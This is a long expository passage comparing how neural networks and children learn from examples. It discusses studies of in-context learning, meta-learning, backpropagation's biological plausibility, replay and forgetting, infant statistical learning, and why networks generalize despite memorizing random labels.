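Treating pretraining as evolution or as early infancy makes sense only if slow training can produce a learner that needs few examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated when this happens. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In each training sequence, the network saw eight labeled images and then a ninth, whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by storing labels in its weights. In some sequences,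 which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find the label there.

One test measured in-context learning. The network was given two characters that were not in its training data, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Another test measured what the network had stored in its weights. It used familiar characters with no matching example in the sequence, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

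Burstier training data improved in-context learning and weakened learning in the weights. So did using more characters, from 100 up to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which the researchers got by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters, and some networks lost it again as training went on. As long as all the characters were equally common, no network kept both abilities. To get both, the researchers had to make a few characters common and most of them rare, following Zipf's law:

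p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α,

where x is a character's rank by frequency. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears one-tenth as often as the most common. Networks did well on both tests at about that value, which is also roughly the value for words in natural languages. The design of the network mattered too. LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, despite having the same data and as many weights as the transformers.

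Nobody designed this training to reward fast learning on new characters, so the result offers a possible mechanism for the infancy mapping. Chan and colleagues suggest that uneven experience might prepare infants for rapid learning, and babies do get bursty data, such as when they keep seeing the same cup at breakfast. But they also compare the weights to the neocortex, which learns gradually, and the prompt to the hippocampus, which holds recent associations. People use both throughout life, so if the comparison is right, slow and fast learning happen side by side, and none of the three mappings has the timing quite right.

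### Practice at combining words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained directly for the fast learning that Chan and colleagues had left to emerge. They used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones.

Their task used an invented language whose instructions stood for sequences of colored circles. "Dax" meant red and "lug" meant blue, "dax fep" meant red three times, and "dax kiki lug" meant blue and then red. Participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions, some longer than any they had studied. The 25 people included in the results got 80.7% of the new instructions exactly right.

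The network was a small transformer with 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, 14 study examples and 10 questions. For the test they froze the weights and put the study examples in the input, so the network could learn the new language only in context. It averaged 82.4% overall. On longer outputs it scored 77.8%, compared with 72.5% for people. The training targets included human-like mistakes at about the rate people made them, so the similarity of the averages is weaker evidence than the network's ability to interpret new combinations at all. On an existing benchmark in which "jump" appears in only one training example, an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the new combinations wrong, and meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.22%.

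The same network failed every time on the benchmark's longer outputs, and on several kinds of new sentence structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks used in training. They say they are modeling an adult's skill, not how the adult acquired it, and that practice on so many artificial grammars is not developmentally plausible, but they think children may improve through some kind of practice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after meta-learning, such a network did better when examples of the same kind came in a block than when they were mixed, as people do on the same task.

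### Giving a network a head start on language

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to give a network a bias they had chosen. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis, and adjusts those probabilities as it gets examples. They chose a prior that favors formal languages with short definitions. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB.

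They then ran 25,000 episodes, each with a language drawn from this prior. In each one they copied an LSTM, trained the copy on some strings from the language, and tested it on others. They used its errors to adjust the original network, so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. If the copy takes only one training step, the procedure is

θ′ = θ − a∇L_train(θ), then θ_new = θ − b∇L_test(θ′).

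θ stands for the starting weights, θ′ for the copy's weights after training, and a and b for the step sizes. Both formulas take the slope with respect to θ. The second uses the copy's loss to change the original's weights.

On 56 test languages, the resulting network learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program written for the purpose. An otherwise identical network that started from random weights needed about ten times as many. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same method to learning concepts.

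Meta-learning helped much less with English. In a preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) trained networks on about 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, less than a child hears in a year by the estimate above. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point. Meta-learning lowered it only from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when a small network had just one thirty-second of the text, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. That makes sense, since a bias matters most when examples are scarce.

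Two comments on the work dispute what it shows. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method supplies good starting weights and not a prior. A prior influences a Bayesian learner throughout learning, but nothing in the network's later training keeps its weights near their starting values. Well and colleagues reexamined small training sets over which McCoy and Griffiths had made only 6 to 15 passes, and found that longer training worsened performance on new strings. They also objected that the original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, a network trained on 1,000 strings had a perfect score, yet it misjudged where a string should end once there were more than 38 A's. The Bayesian program had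 found the rule, so it has no such limit.

The network had still gone well beyond its examples, none of which had more than 16 A's. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue that meta-learning gives a network useful parts, such as a counter, and not a preference for simple rules. A counter that works up to about 40 and then drifts would produce this result.

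On the other side, *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) treats the starting weights as a learned prior and cites a mathematical equivalence. Well and colleagues answer that the proof covers linear regression under conditions that do not hold here. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* introduces a way to learn a prior explicitly, as a probability distribution over weights, from a collection of datasets.

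The disagreement matters for the comparison with evolution. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people got their biases through meta-learning, but their two-level procedure has the same form as Zador's nested loops. If evolution gave children only a good starting point, years of experience might wear away its effect, as longer training did in the network. An innate bias would then need something to maintain it into adulthood.

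The other comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. It judges language models by the amount of data children receive, so it treats training on language as the counterpart of childhood. Someone who compares the 25,000 episodes to evolution can leave them out of the child's total, but still has to explain why they helped so little with English.

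### Which examples to count

Whether Lake and Baroni's network learns as efficiently as an adult depends on which part of its history is compared with the adult's. At the test it used 14 study examples, the same number as each participant, so it looks equally efficient if its in-context learning is compared with the adult's session of about 23 minutes. It looks far less efficient if the count starts from its random initial weights, because its 100,000 training episodes contained 2.4 million study examples and questions, about 170,000 times as many. But a comparison that includes those episodes should also include the adult's years of hearing and using language, and whatever evolution contributed before that.

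For language models, too, the ratio of 10,000 or more between the words a model is trained on and the words a child hears measures efficiency only if pretraining corresponds to childhood. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the fair comparison is between the examples in a prompt and the examples a person needs for the same task. If it corresponds to early infancy, we should count only the words the child hears before the helpless period ends, when she has not yet said much. We have to specify which stage we mean before we can claim that networks need more examples than people, or as few.

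## How an example changes each learner

Comparing totals of examples leaves out what each example does to the learner. That depends partly on the learning signal, the information that determines how the learner changes. Engineers use three main kinds. Classifiers are corrected against labels, language models predict the next word, and models like the one trained on Sam's recordings contrast matching pairs with mismatched ones. Gradient descent works the same way with all three because each yields a loss, but a child would have to get each signal from a very different kind of experience.

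### Which signals reach a child

Adults occasionally name things for children and sometimes correct their mistakes. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970), in *Derivational complexity and order of acquisition in child speech*, found that parents mostly let young children's bad grammar pass but objected when a sentence was false. A girl who calls a fox "dog" may therefore hear "no, that's a fox," but if she says "him a fox," her parents may agree. Children thus receive some labels with correction, at least for names, whereas a classifier receives a correction after every training example.

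There is direct evidence that infants predict. Emberson, Richards and Aslin (2015), in *Top-down modulation in the infant brain*, taught six-month-olds that a sound went with a picture and then sometimes left the picture out. The infants' visual cortex responded anyway, so their brains evidently register when an expected picture is missing. The experiment doesn't show whether the surprise then changes connections in the brain, as a wrong guess changes a language model's weights.

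Contrast is harder to assess. A contrastive network compares each example with the others in its batch, while a toddler looking at a ball is unlikely to hold dozens of other moments in mind for comparison. Still, the effect of separate names that LaTourrette and colleagues measured in infants resembles the effect of contrastive training, though the process behind it may be quite different.

Some visual categories form before this naming could help. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* describes a study in which neuroscientists in Dublin recruited 130 two-month-olds and scanned their brains while showing them pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The scans showed activity patterns that distinguished the categories. Infants that young can hardly have learned these from labels, but prediction or contrast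 between images might produce such patterns, and so might some innate organization of the visual system.

### How backpropagation assigns blame

A very small network is enough to show how backpropagation calculates each weight's share of an error and why a brain would have difficulty doing the same.

Suppose a network has one input, two middle units and an output unit like the logistic unit described earlier. The input is 1, and both weights leading to the middle units are 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the middle units pass on what they receive unchanged, so each outputs 0.5. The weights from the middle units to the output unit are 1 and −0.2. The output unit's sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4, and its output is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. The correct answer is 1, so the output is about 0.40 too low.

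For a weight leading into a middle unit, the chain rule gives

slope = (output − correct answer) × (weight from that middle unit to the output) × input.

The slope for the first middle unit is −0.40 × 1 × 1 = −0.40, and for the second it is −0.40 × (−0.2) × 1 = 0.08. Training therefore raises the first weight and lowers the second. Lowering the second weight helps because the second middle unit pushes the output down, and a lower weight reduces that effect. In deeper networks the algorithm repeats this multiplication layer by layer, passing the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward.

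A computer can look up the weights 1 and −0.2 in memory, but a neuron cannot. The synapses that connect neurons mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need separate return connections with matching strengths, and would have to keep them matched as learning changed the forward ones. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem and know of no mechanism that would solve it exactly. Two other difficulties are that the error can be positive or negative, whereas a neuron either fires or does not, and that each neuron would have to retain a trace of its earlier activity until the error arrived.

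### Approximations that a brain might use

The connections that carry errors back may not have to match the forward connections. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the networks still learned.

The small network shows why this can work. Suppose both return weights are fixed at 1 and the step size is 1. Both middle units now receive the same error signal, so the weights leading into them both rise by 0.40. This is wrong for the second unit, whose weight to the output is negative. But that weight also rises by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, from −0.2 to about 0, and after another step it is 0.23. The return weight of 1 now has the right sign because the forward weight has become positive. Over the two steps, the output rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and then to 0.87.

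This alignment is much less reliable in a large network. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) found that random feedback and some related methods did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes an approach that did nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. It adjusts the return weights to match the forward ones, using only signals available at each connection. In predictive coding, another proposal, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the local mismatch determines how the weights change. Under certain conditions, these changes approximate those of backpropagation.

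These results show that a brain could do something similar. To find evidence that one does, researchers have to record from neurons while an animal learns. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2023) did this in the preprint *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*, using mice that learned to rotate a pattern on a screen with only their brain activity. The researchers chose a handful of neurons whose activity turned the pattern toward the target and another handful whose activity turned it away. Signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, had opposite signs in the two groups and predicted how each neuron's activity would change. If the brain broadcast a single "good" or "bad" signal, it would have been the same in both groups.

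This experiment is good evidence that individual neurons get their own teaching signals, which is the most important thing backpropagation provides. It doesn't show how the brain computes those signals or whether they pass through many layers. Nobody can do the same experiment on a child, so we still mostly don't know how closely gradient descent resembles the change in a child's brain.

### Why new learning can erase old

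Both learners also have to keep what they know while they learn something new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small network on addition facts that involve 1 until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on facts that involve 2. Its accuracy on the first set collapsed almost as soon as this second training began, and it even lost 2 + 1, which was in both sets. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Children who move on to adding 2 may make some mistakes when adding 1, but they don't forget everything they learned about it.

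The earlier dog and cat photographs show how this happens. After one step on each, the unit's output for the dog was 0.55. Another step on the cat lowers it to 0.48, so the unit no longer classifies the dog as a dog. If the training program adds another step on the dog before the second step on the cat, the output for the dog ends at 0.60, and the output for the cat still falls, to 0.38. Engineers often mix old examples with new ones in this way when they train a language model further.

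A child can't make last month's experiences happen again, but in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that her brain replays them. On their account, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other experiences. The neocortex learns slowly, a little from each exposure, so it can extract what many experiences share. The hippocampus later replays its memories, mixing recent ones with the neocortex's continuing experience, and the neocortex absorbs them without losing what it has already learned.

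Several kinds of evidence support this. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones, as one would expect if the older ones had moved to the neocortex. In *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994), Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. The evidence for infants is less direct. *Generalization of word meanings during infant sleep* (Friedrich and colleagues, 2015) found that infants who napped after learning names for objects extended them to new objects of the same kind, while infants who stayed awake did not. Replay would explain this result, but the researchers could not observe it.

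### Learning from a thousand days of speech

A network that learns day by day, as a child does, should then need something like replay. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, built such a network and trained a separate copy on the speech around each of eight children. The figures here come from the preprint, released in March 2026. Science later published the work, according to a Russian news report, Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

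The recordings are far denser than the 61 hours from Sam's camera. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 families, mainly in New Jersey, who let researchers record their main living areas for 12 to 14 hours a day. The families could have recordings deleted, and each child can have the whole record deleted at 18. For each of the eight children in the modeling study, the recordings captured 1,900 to 6,600 hours of nearby speech, or 6 million to 27 million words.

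Each copy of the network, which the researchers call a learning agent, starts with random weights and learns entirely by prediction. An encoder learns to sort the speech into 512 kinds of sound unit, each 20 milliseconds long, by filling in hidden stretches. A decoder learns to predict the next unit from the ones before it. The agent gets no pictures and no markers for where words begin.

The agent receives speech in chronological order. Training starts at a simulated age of two months with two hours of speech a day and reaches eight hours a day by 14 months. After each day's speech, the agent processes an equally long sample of speech from earlier days, in which recent days are the most likely to appear. At 25 exposures a day, the agent makes one pass through new speech and 24 through old.

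The agents acquired 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes on average, within about 12 to 15 months. For one child, whom the researchers call Coral, the agent learned 38 phonemes, all but the "zh" sound in "measure," which was too rare. It also learned thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard vocabulary checklist by 24 months, at about the pace estimated for Coral. Raviv and colleagues compared the ages at which each agent and its child reached 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the checklist. The average difference was 22 days, with a range of 15 to 56 days across the children.

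Coral's agent learned words poorly with one to five exposures a day. It needed about 25 to 30, and more than that helped very little. With 10% of the daily speech, the agent learned no checklist words by 24 months, and with 30% it learned 80. With 70%, it learned about 90% as many words as it did with all the speech.

### What the match shows

The researchers had used each child's vocabulary curve to set up the agent, so an average error of 22 days over two years is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds.

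| Setting | How Raviv and colleagues chose it for each child |
|---|---|
| Batch size | The agent makes about 100,000 weight updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words |
| Decoder's learning rate | It rises around the age at which the child knew half the checklist |
| Exposures per day | 25, 30, 35 or 40, whichever best matched the child's curve |

The batch size, which is the amount of speech the agent processes before it changes its weights, follows from a simple equation:

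updates = hours of speech × exposures per day × updates per hour.

Suppose a child understands 50 words after hearing 1,000 hours of speech. With 25 exposures, her agent needs 100,000 / (1,000 × 25) = 4 updates per hour. If another child takes 2,000 hours, his agent needs 2. So a child who learns late gets an agent that learns slowly, regardless of the speech in either home.

So the 22-day figure measures how well the agents can fit the children's curves, not how well they predict them. Consistent with this, the agents closely matched the age at which each child reached half the checklist, which the settings largely control. They only partly matched the steepness of the curves, because they tended to start late and then learn faster than the children. A much harder test would be to fit the settings on a child's first year and predict her second. Another hard test would be to give every agent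 the same settings and see whether differences in speech alone explain which children learn earlier.

The children's curves are also partly estimates. Caregivers' reports of which words a child understood ended at 16 months, and the researchers extended the curves from there. Some children did not reach half the checklist until about 22 months, so even their halfway point is an extrapolation. For three children, the researchers extended the agent's curve too, because the speech ran out after 14 to 20 months of training. The caregivers' reports can also be doubtful. One caregiver reported that a child understood more than 150 words at eight months, which Raviv and colleagues call exceptionally high.

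To avoid noise and echoes, the researchers replaced the actual recordings with synthetic speech. They transcribed the recordings and had a text-to-speech program read the transcripts in eight female voices, one of them modeled on the child's mother. They kept a passage only if speech-recognition software could transcribe it accurately. The agents had no built-in knowledge of English sounds, but the programs that prepared their input relied on a lot of it. Phonemes are also considerably easier to learn from this clean speech than from speech in a noisy kitchen.

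The most important difference is what counts as learning a word. The agent is counted as having learned "ball" once it has confidently predicted the word's sounds 15 times in new speech, and the child once her caregiver reports that she understands it. An agent that has never seen a ball can meet its standard without linking the word to anything, so the two curves measure different things. Raviv and colleagues also found strong agreement in the order in which nouns were learned, which is harder to explain by the fitted settings. But the agent cannot pass until a word has occurred at least 15 times, which favors common words, and children may also learn those early because they hear them often.

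Even for the child, giving a single date for when a word was learned is a simplification. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, 2026) combined data from many studies and found that children's word recognition keeps improving from infancy through age five.

Despite these objections, the study shows that a network can use prediction to find regularities in roughly the words that surround one child, provided that it goes over them many times. The regularities must be in the speech itself, because no choice of batch size could teach an agent thousands of word forms without them. This weakens the argument that children need innate knowledge of particular sounds or words to start learning, though it does not address grammar or meaning.

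The evidence about replay is weaker than it looks. Going from 25 exposures to one removes the replay, but it also removes 96% of the weight updates if the batch size stays the same. The decoder's learning rate also rises only after a set number of updates, however many days have passed. If the researchers left this schedule unchanged, an agent with one exposure a day would never reach that rise and would fail to learn words for that reason alone.

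The same problem could explain why the agent needed so much speech. Coral's fitted curve passes the halfway mark at about 16 months, when the simulated schedule has supplied roughly half of the speech it supplies by 24 months. An agent given less than about half of the daily speech would therefore get fewer updates by 24 months than the full schedule provides by 16. Performance dropped near that level, between 30% and 70% of the daily speech. It would be unwise to conclude that a child who hears less than eight hours of speech a day will learn few words.

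The amount of replay is also hard to fit into a night's sleep. If a child hears eight hours of speech a day, 25 exposures to it come to 200 hours, of which 192 are replay. A child who slept for 12 hours would have to replay speech at 16 times its original speed. Rats replay experiences faster than they lived them, so this isn't impossible, but nobody has shown that infants replay anywhere near this much speech.

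The vocabulary count also does not test the complementary learning systems account's claim that replay protects old knowledge. A word stays on the list once the agent has made 15 correct predictions, even if the agent later forgets it. A direct test would give one agent replay and another the same number of updates on only each day's new speech, then test both on words they had last heard months before.

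## Learning as finding trends in examples

The networks that Raviv and colleagues trained learned thousands of word forms from regularities in speech alone. According to the trend-finding view, all learning from examples works this way. The learner extracts statistical regularities from the examples, and those regularities determine how it treats a new case. Whether this view is right depends on which of at least three meanings of "trend" is intended.

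Someone who notices that the highest tides come around full and new moons has found a co-occurrence, a fact about which things appear together. Someone who measures the water level every hour and draws a curve through the measurements has found a smooth function. She can use the curve to estimate the level at half past three, between two measurements, but not to predict next month's levels. Someone who knows how the Moon and Sun pull on the oceans has found the process that generated the measurements, and can use it to work out next year's tides.

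It is easy to show that children and neural networks both learn which things occur together. Both plausibly learn smooth functions too, but researchers strongly disagree about whether either recovers the processes that generated the examples from the examples alone.

### Minimizing the average loss

For networks, the trend-finding view has an exact form. Carnegie Mellon University's *Neural Networks* (2022), a set of lecture notes, defines the quantity that training reduces as the average loss over the examples:

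R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)).

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct output, f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output with weights w, and ℓ is the loss on a single example.

Minimizing this average is a good way to find co-occurrences. Suppose the syllable "ku" occurs 90 times in some speech, and "ti," "go" and "da" each follow it 30 times. A network that predicts the next syllable after "ku" has the lowest average loss, about 1.10, when it gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. If it gave "ti" a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the loss would be about 1.16. So gradient descent pushes the network toward the true frequencies without anyone programming it to count.

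But the formula covers only the n examples. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs on all of them have the same average loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

### Statistical learning in infants

Infants pick up syllable frequencies too. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played babies two minutes of synthesized speech. It consisted of four invented words, such as "pabiku," "golatu" and "daropi," in random order without pauses. The only clue to where a word ended was the transitional probability:

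P(next syllable | current syllable) = count of the pair / count of the current syllable.

Inside a word, the probability of the next syllable given the current one is 1. For example, "bi" always follows "pa." Across a word boundary it is about 1/3, since any of the other three words may come next. The babies then heard some of the words and some sequences that straddled a boundary, such as "tudaro." They listened nearly a second longer to the straddling sequences, presumably because these were less familiar.

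"Tudaro" had also occurred less often than the words, so the babies might just have remembered common sequences. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) ruled this out by making two of the words twice as common as the others. The sequences that crossed the boundary between those two words were then exactly as common as the rarer words, and babies still distinguished these sequences from the rarer words.

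It is less clear how well this ability extends to real speech. Johnson and Tyler (2010), in *Testing the limits of statistical learning for word segmentation*, found that babies failed to pick out invented words when the words varied in length, even though the transitional probabilities were just as informative. But Pelucchi, Hay and Saffran (2009) found that babies from English-speaking homes succeeded with real Italian sentences.

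*Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* (Smith and Yu, 2008) tested whether infants can link words to objects by tracking which ones occur together. Infants of 12 and 14 months saw two unfamiliar objects at a time and heard two unfamiliar words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. Each of the six words occurred ten times, always with its own object and about twice with each of the other five. After less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the correct object when they heard its name.

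Smith and Yu's result is consistent with trend finding, but a learner could also get it without keeping any tallies. She could guess one meaning for a word, keep the guess if it fits the next scene, and guess again if it doesn't. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, found that adults behaved this way. After a wrong guess, they did no better than chance the next time they heard the word, although the right object had been in view before. The experiment with infants therefore shows that they can use the co-occurrence of words and objects, but not whether they do so by accumulating statistics or by testing hypotheses.

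### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) take the trend-finding view further in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting enormous numbers of connections until their outputs fit the examples, without explicitly modeling the process that produced those examples. They call this direct fit and compare it to natural selection, which produced wings without anyone understanding aerodynamics. By their estimate, a cubic millimeter of human cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, so the brain has enough of them to learn this way.

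In an experiment demonstrating this idea, a network with about 180,600 weights learned from 10,000 points on a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly. When the test range was widened to between −15 and 15, its predictions outside the training range were useless, whereas a person who had recognized the sine wave could have continued it to any value of x.

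Hasson and colleagues don't think this counts against direct fit. They trained the same network again on 30,000 points across the whole wider range, this time from a curve that followed the sine wave only in the middle and a random path on either side. The network learned the whole curve, while the sine formula would have failed on most of it. They think the world is usually more like this second curve, and that a learner with enough varied examples therefore does better to fit them than to look for a formula.

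Hasson and colleagues use face recognition as their main real-life example. FaceNet, a Google network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, can recognize people who were not in its training set. Hasson and colleagues say the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones, just as people tend to be worse at recognizing faces from groups they rarely meet. People know about 5,000 faces, and a network trained on about that many should perform more like people, a prediction that is useful because it can be tested.

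Their requirement that examples cover the world densely is hard to meet when the examples can vary in many ways. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line fairly well, but a square needs 100 and a cube 1,000. FaceNet represents a face with 128 numbers, and covering all their combinations equally well would take 10¹²⁸ examples. Direct fit can work only because real faces vary in far fewer ways than 128 numbers allow, as Hasson and colleagues assume. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with data as complex as images, a new case almost never lies within the region that the training examples enclose. "Inside the range" therefore can't mean what it meant for the sine wave. Without some other way to tell in advance which cases are inside, one could explain every success as interpolation and every failure as extrapolation.

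*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from simulations that direct fit is a viable strategy for learning to see. Animals may learn this way, but they could also use another strategy. Hasson and colleagues accept that people can also find global rules and apply them in completely new situations, and they don't know how that ability arises from direct fit.

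### Examples do not determine the trend

Even a learner with no interest in generating processes has to choose among the functions that fit. Suppose the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Almost everyone sees the trend y = 2x and expects 8 at x = 4. But another function also fits:

y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The extra term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4 it equals 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so this function predicts 14. Multiplying the extra term by any number c gives another curve through the same three points, with a prediction of 8 + 6c. So for any number, some curve fits the examples perfectly and predicts that number next. A fourth example would eliminate most of these curves, but infinitely many others would still fit.

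The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about categories in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the emeralds that miners will dig up after that date.

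Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen," which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. She would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise." Goodman's own solution was that we rely on "green" because people have successfully used it for predictions in the past.

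When several trends fit the examples equally well, which one a learner picks up depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference for some trends over others. Saying that a learner finds the trend in the examples is therefore only part of the explanation.

### Memorizing random labels

A network's preference for trends could have been so weak that it just memorized the examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on the true labels, then trained it again from scratch with every label replaced by a random one.

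| Labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would label 10% of the new photographs correctly. Networks could also learn random labels for images of pure noise. On a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, another network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

A perfect score in training is no evidence that a network has found a trend, because it may have memorized the examples. More surprisingly, a network with enough capacity to memorize all its training examples still generalized well when the labels were correct. Several standard theories could not explain this, because they predicted good generalization only for learners too limited to fit noise.

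A method that only memorizes examples can still generalize to new cases. The notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of the nearest-neighbor method, which stores every example and gives a new case the label of the most similar one. With enough examples, and under reasonable assumptions, its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. It would fail if each case's closest neighbors always had the opposite label.

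Networks that memorize do not seem to follow any such common rule. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different starting weights. The networks agreed on the training photographs, but as training went on they increasingly disagreed on new ones, while each became more confident. Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks on the true labels, which follow a real trend, and these mostly agreed on new photographs too, despite their different starting weights.

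Attri and Guth also found, to their surprise, that networks need fewer passes to memorize each random label when there are more labels to memorize. The number of passes needed to reach 95% accuracy on n examples was about a + b/n, with a near 35 and b around 75,000. By this formula, a sixteenth of the collection takes about 59 passes and the whole of it about 36. They take this as a sign that learning some examples helps the network learn others. Much of the effect may have a more mundane explanation. Making b/n passes through n examples means b presentations for any n, which looks like a fixed amount of initial training that takes fewer passes when the collection is larger. This cannot fully explain the effect, which also appeared for random labels when Attri and Guth kept the number of weight updates per pass roughly constant.

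A network can learn something useful even when its training labels are random. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) repeated the experiment with data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image. The early layers still learned features useful for other tasks, and only the last layers fitted the random labels.

### Why networks generalize anyway

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a problem small enough that the possible solutions can be counted. Each input consisted of seven yes-or-no values, which makes 128 possible inputs, and the correct answer to each was also yes or no. The network trained on 64 of these inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to answer the other 64, or about 18 billion billion, and every one is consistent with the training examples. A learner that picked one at random would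 get half of the new answers right on average.

Networks did much better than that when the correct function was simple, meaning that it had a short description. Mingard and colleagues traced this to a preference that exists before training. When they set a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f was roughly

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) measures the length of its description in bits. The number of functions with a description of length K grows as about 2^K, so complex functions would normally swamp the simple ones. Here the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one.

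They then weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The networks still fitted all 64 training examples, but they generalized much worse when the correct function was simple. Both versions did badly on very complex functions. Because the researchers changed the preference directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success. However, the problems are tiny compared with recognizing a dog, and Mingard and colleagues say there is still no consensus on why large networks generalize.

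Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks there was never much of a mystery. He recommends a flexible learner with a mild preference for simple solutions, and shows that ordinary polynomials behave in the same way as networks if training penalizes the higher powers of x more heavily. One such penalty is

penalty = Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. Take γ = 10 and the two functions from before. The line y = 2x has a penalty of 10 × 2² = 40. The other function multiplies out to x³ − 6x² + 13x − 6, and its penalty is 36 + 1,690 + 3,600 + 1,000 = 6,326. Both fit the three points perfectly, so the penalty decides, and it strongly favors the line. (The line is not quite the cheapest choice, because the penalty also applies to its slope. The cheapest cubic through the three points predicts about 7.8 at x = 4.)

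Wilson also argues that decades-old theory already explains Zhang and colleagues' results. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is now the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. Suppose n is 50,000 and δ is 0.05. If a network compresses to 8,000 bits, its error on new cases is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels, each with ten possible values, takes at least 166,000 bits to describe. The square root is then greater than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, as it should for a network that does no better than guessing. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of a real network trained on CIFAR-10, with millions of weights.

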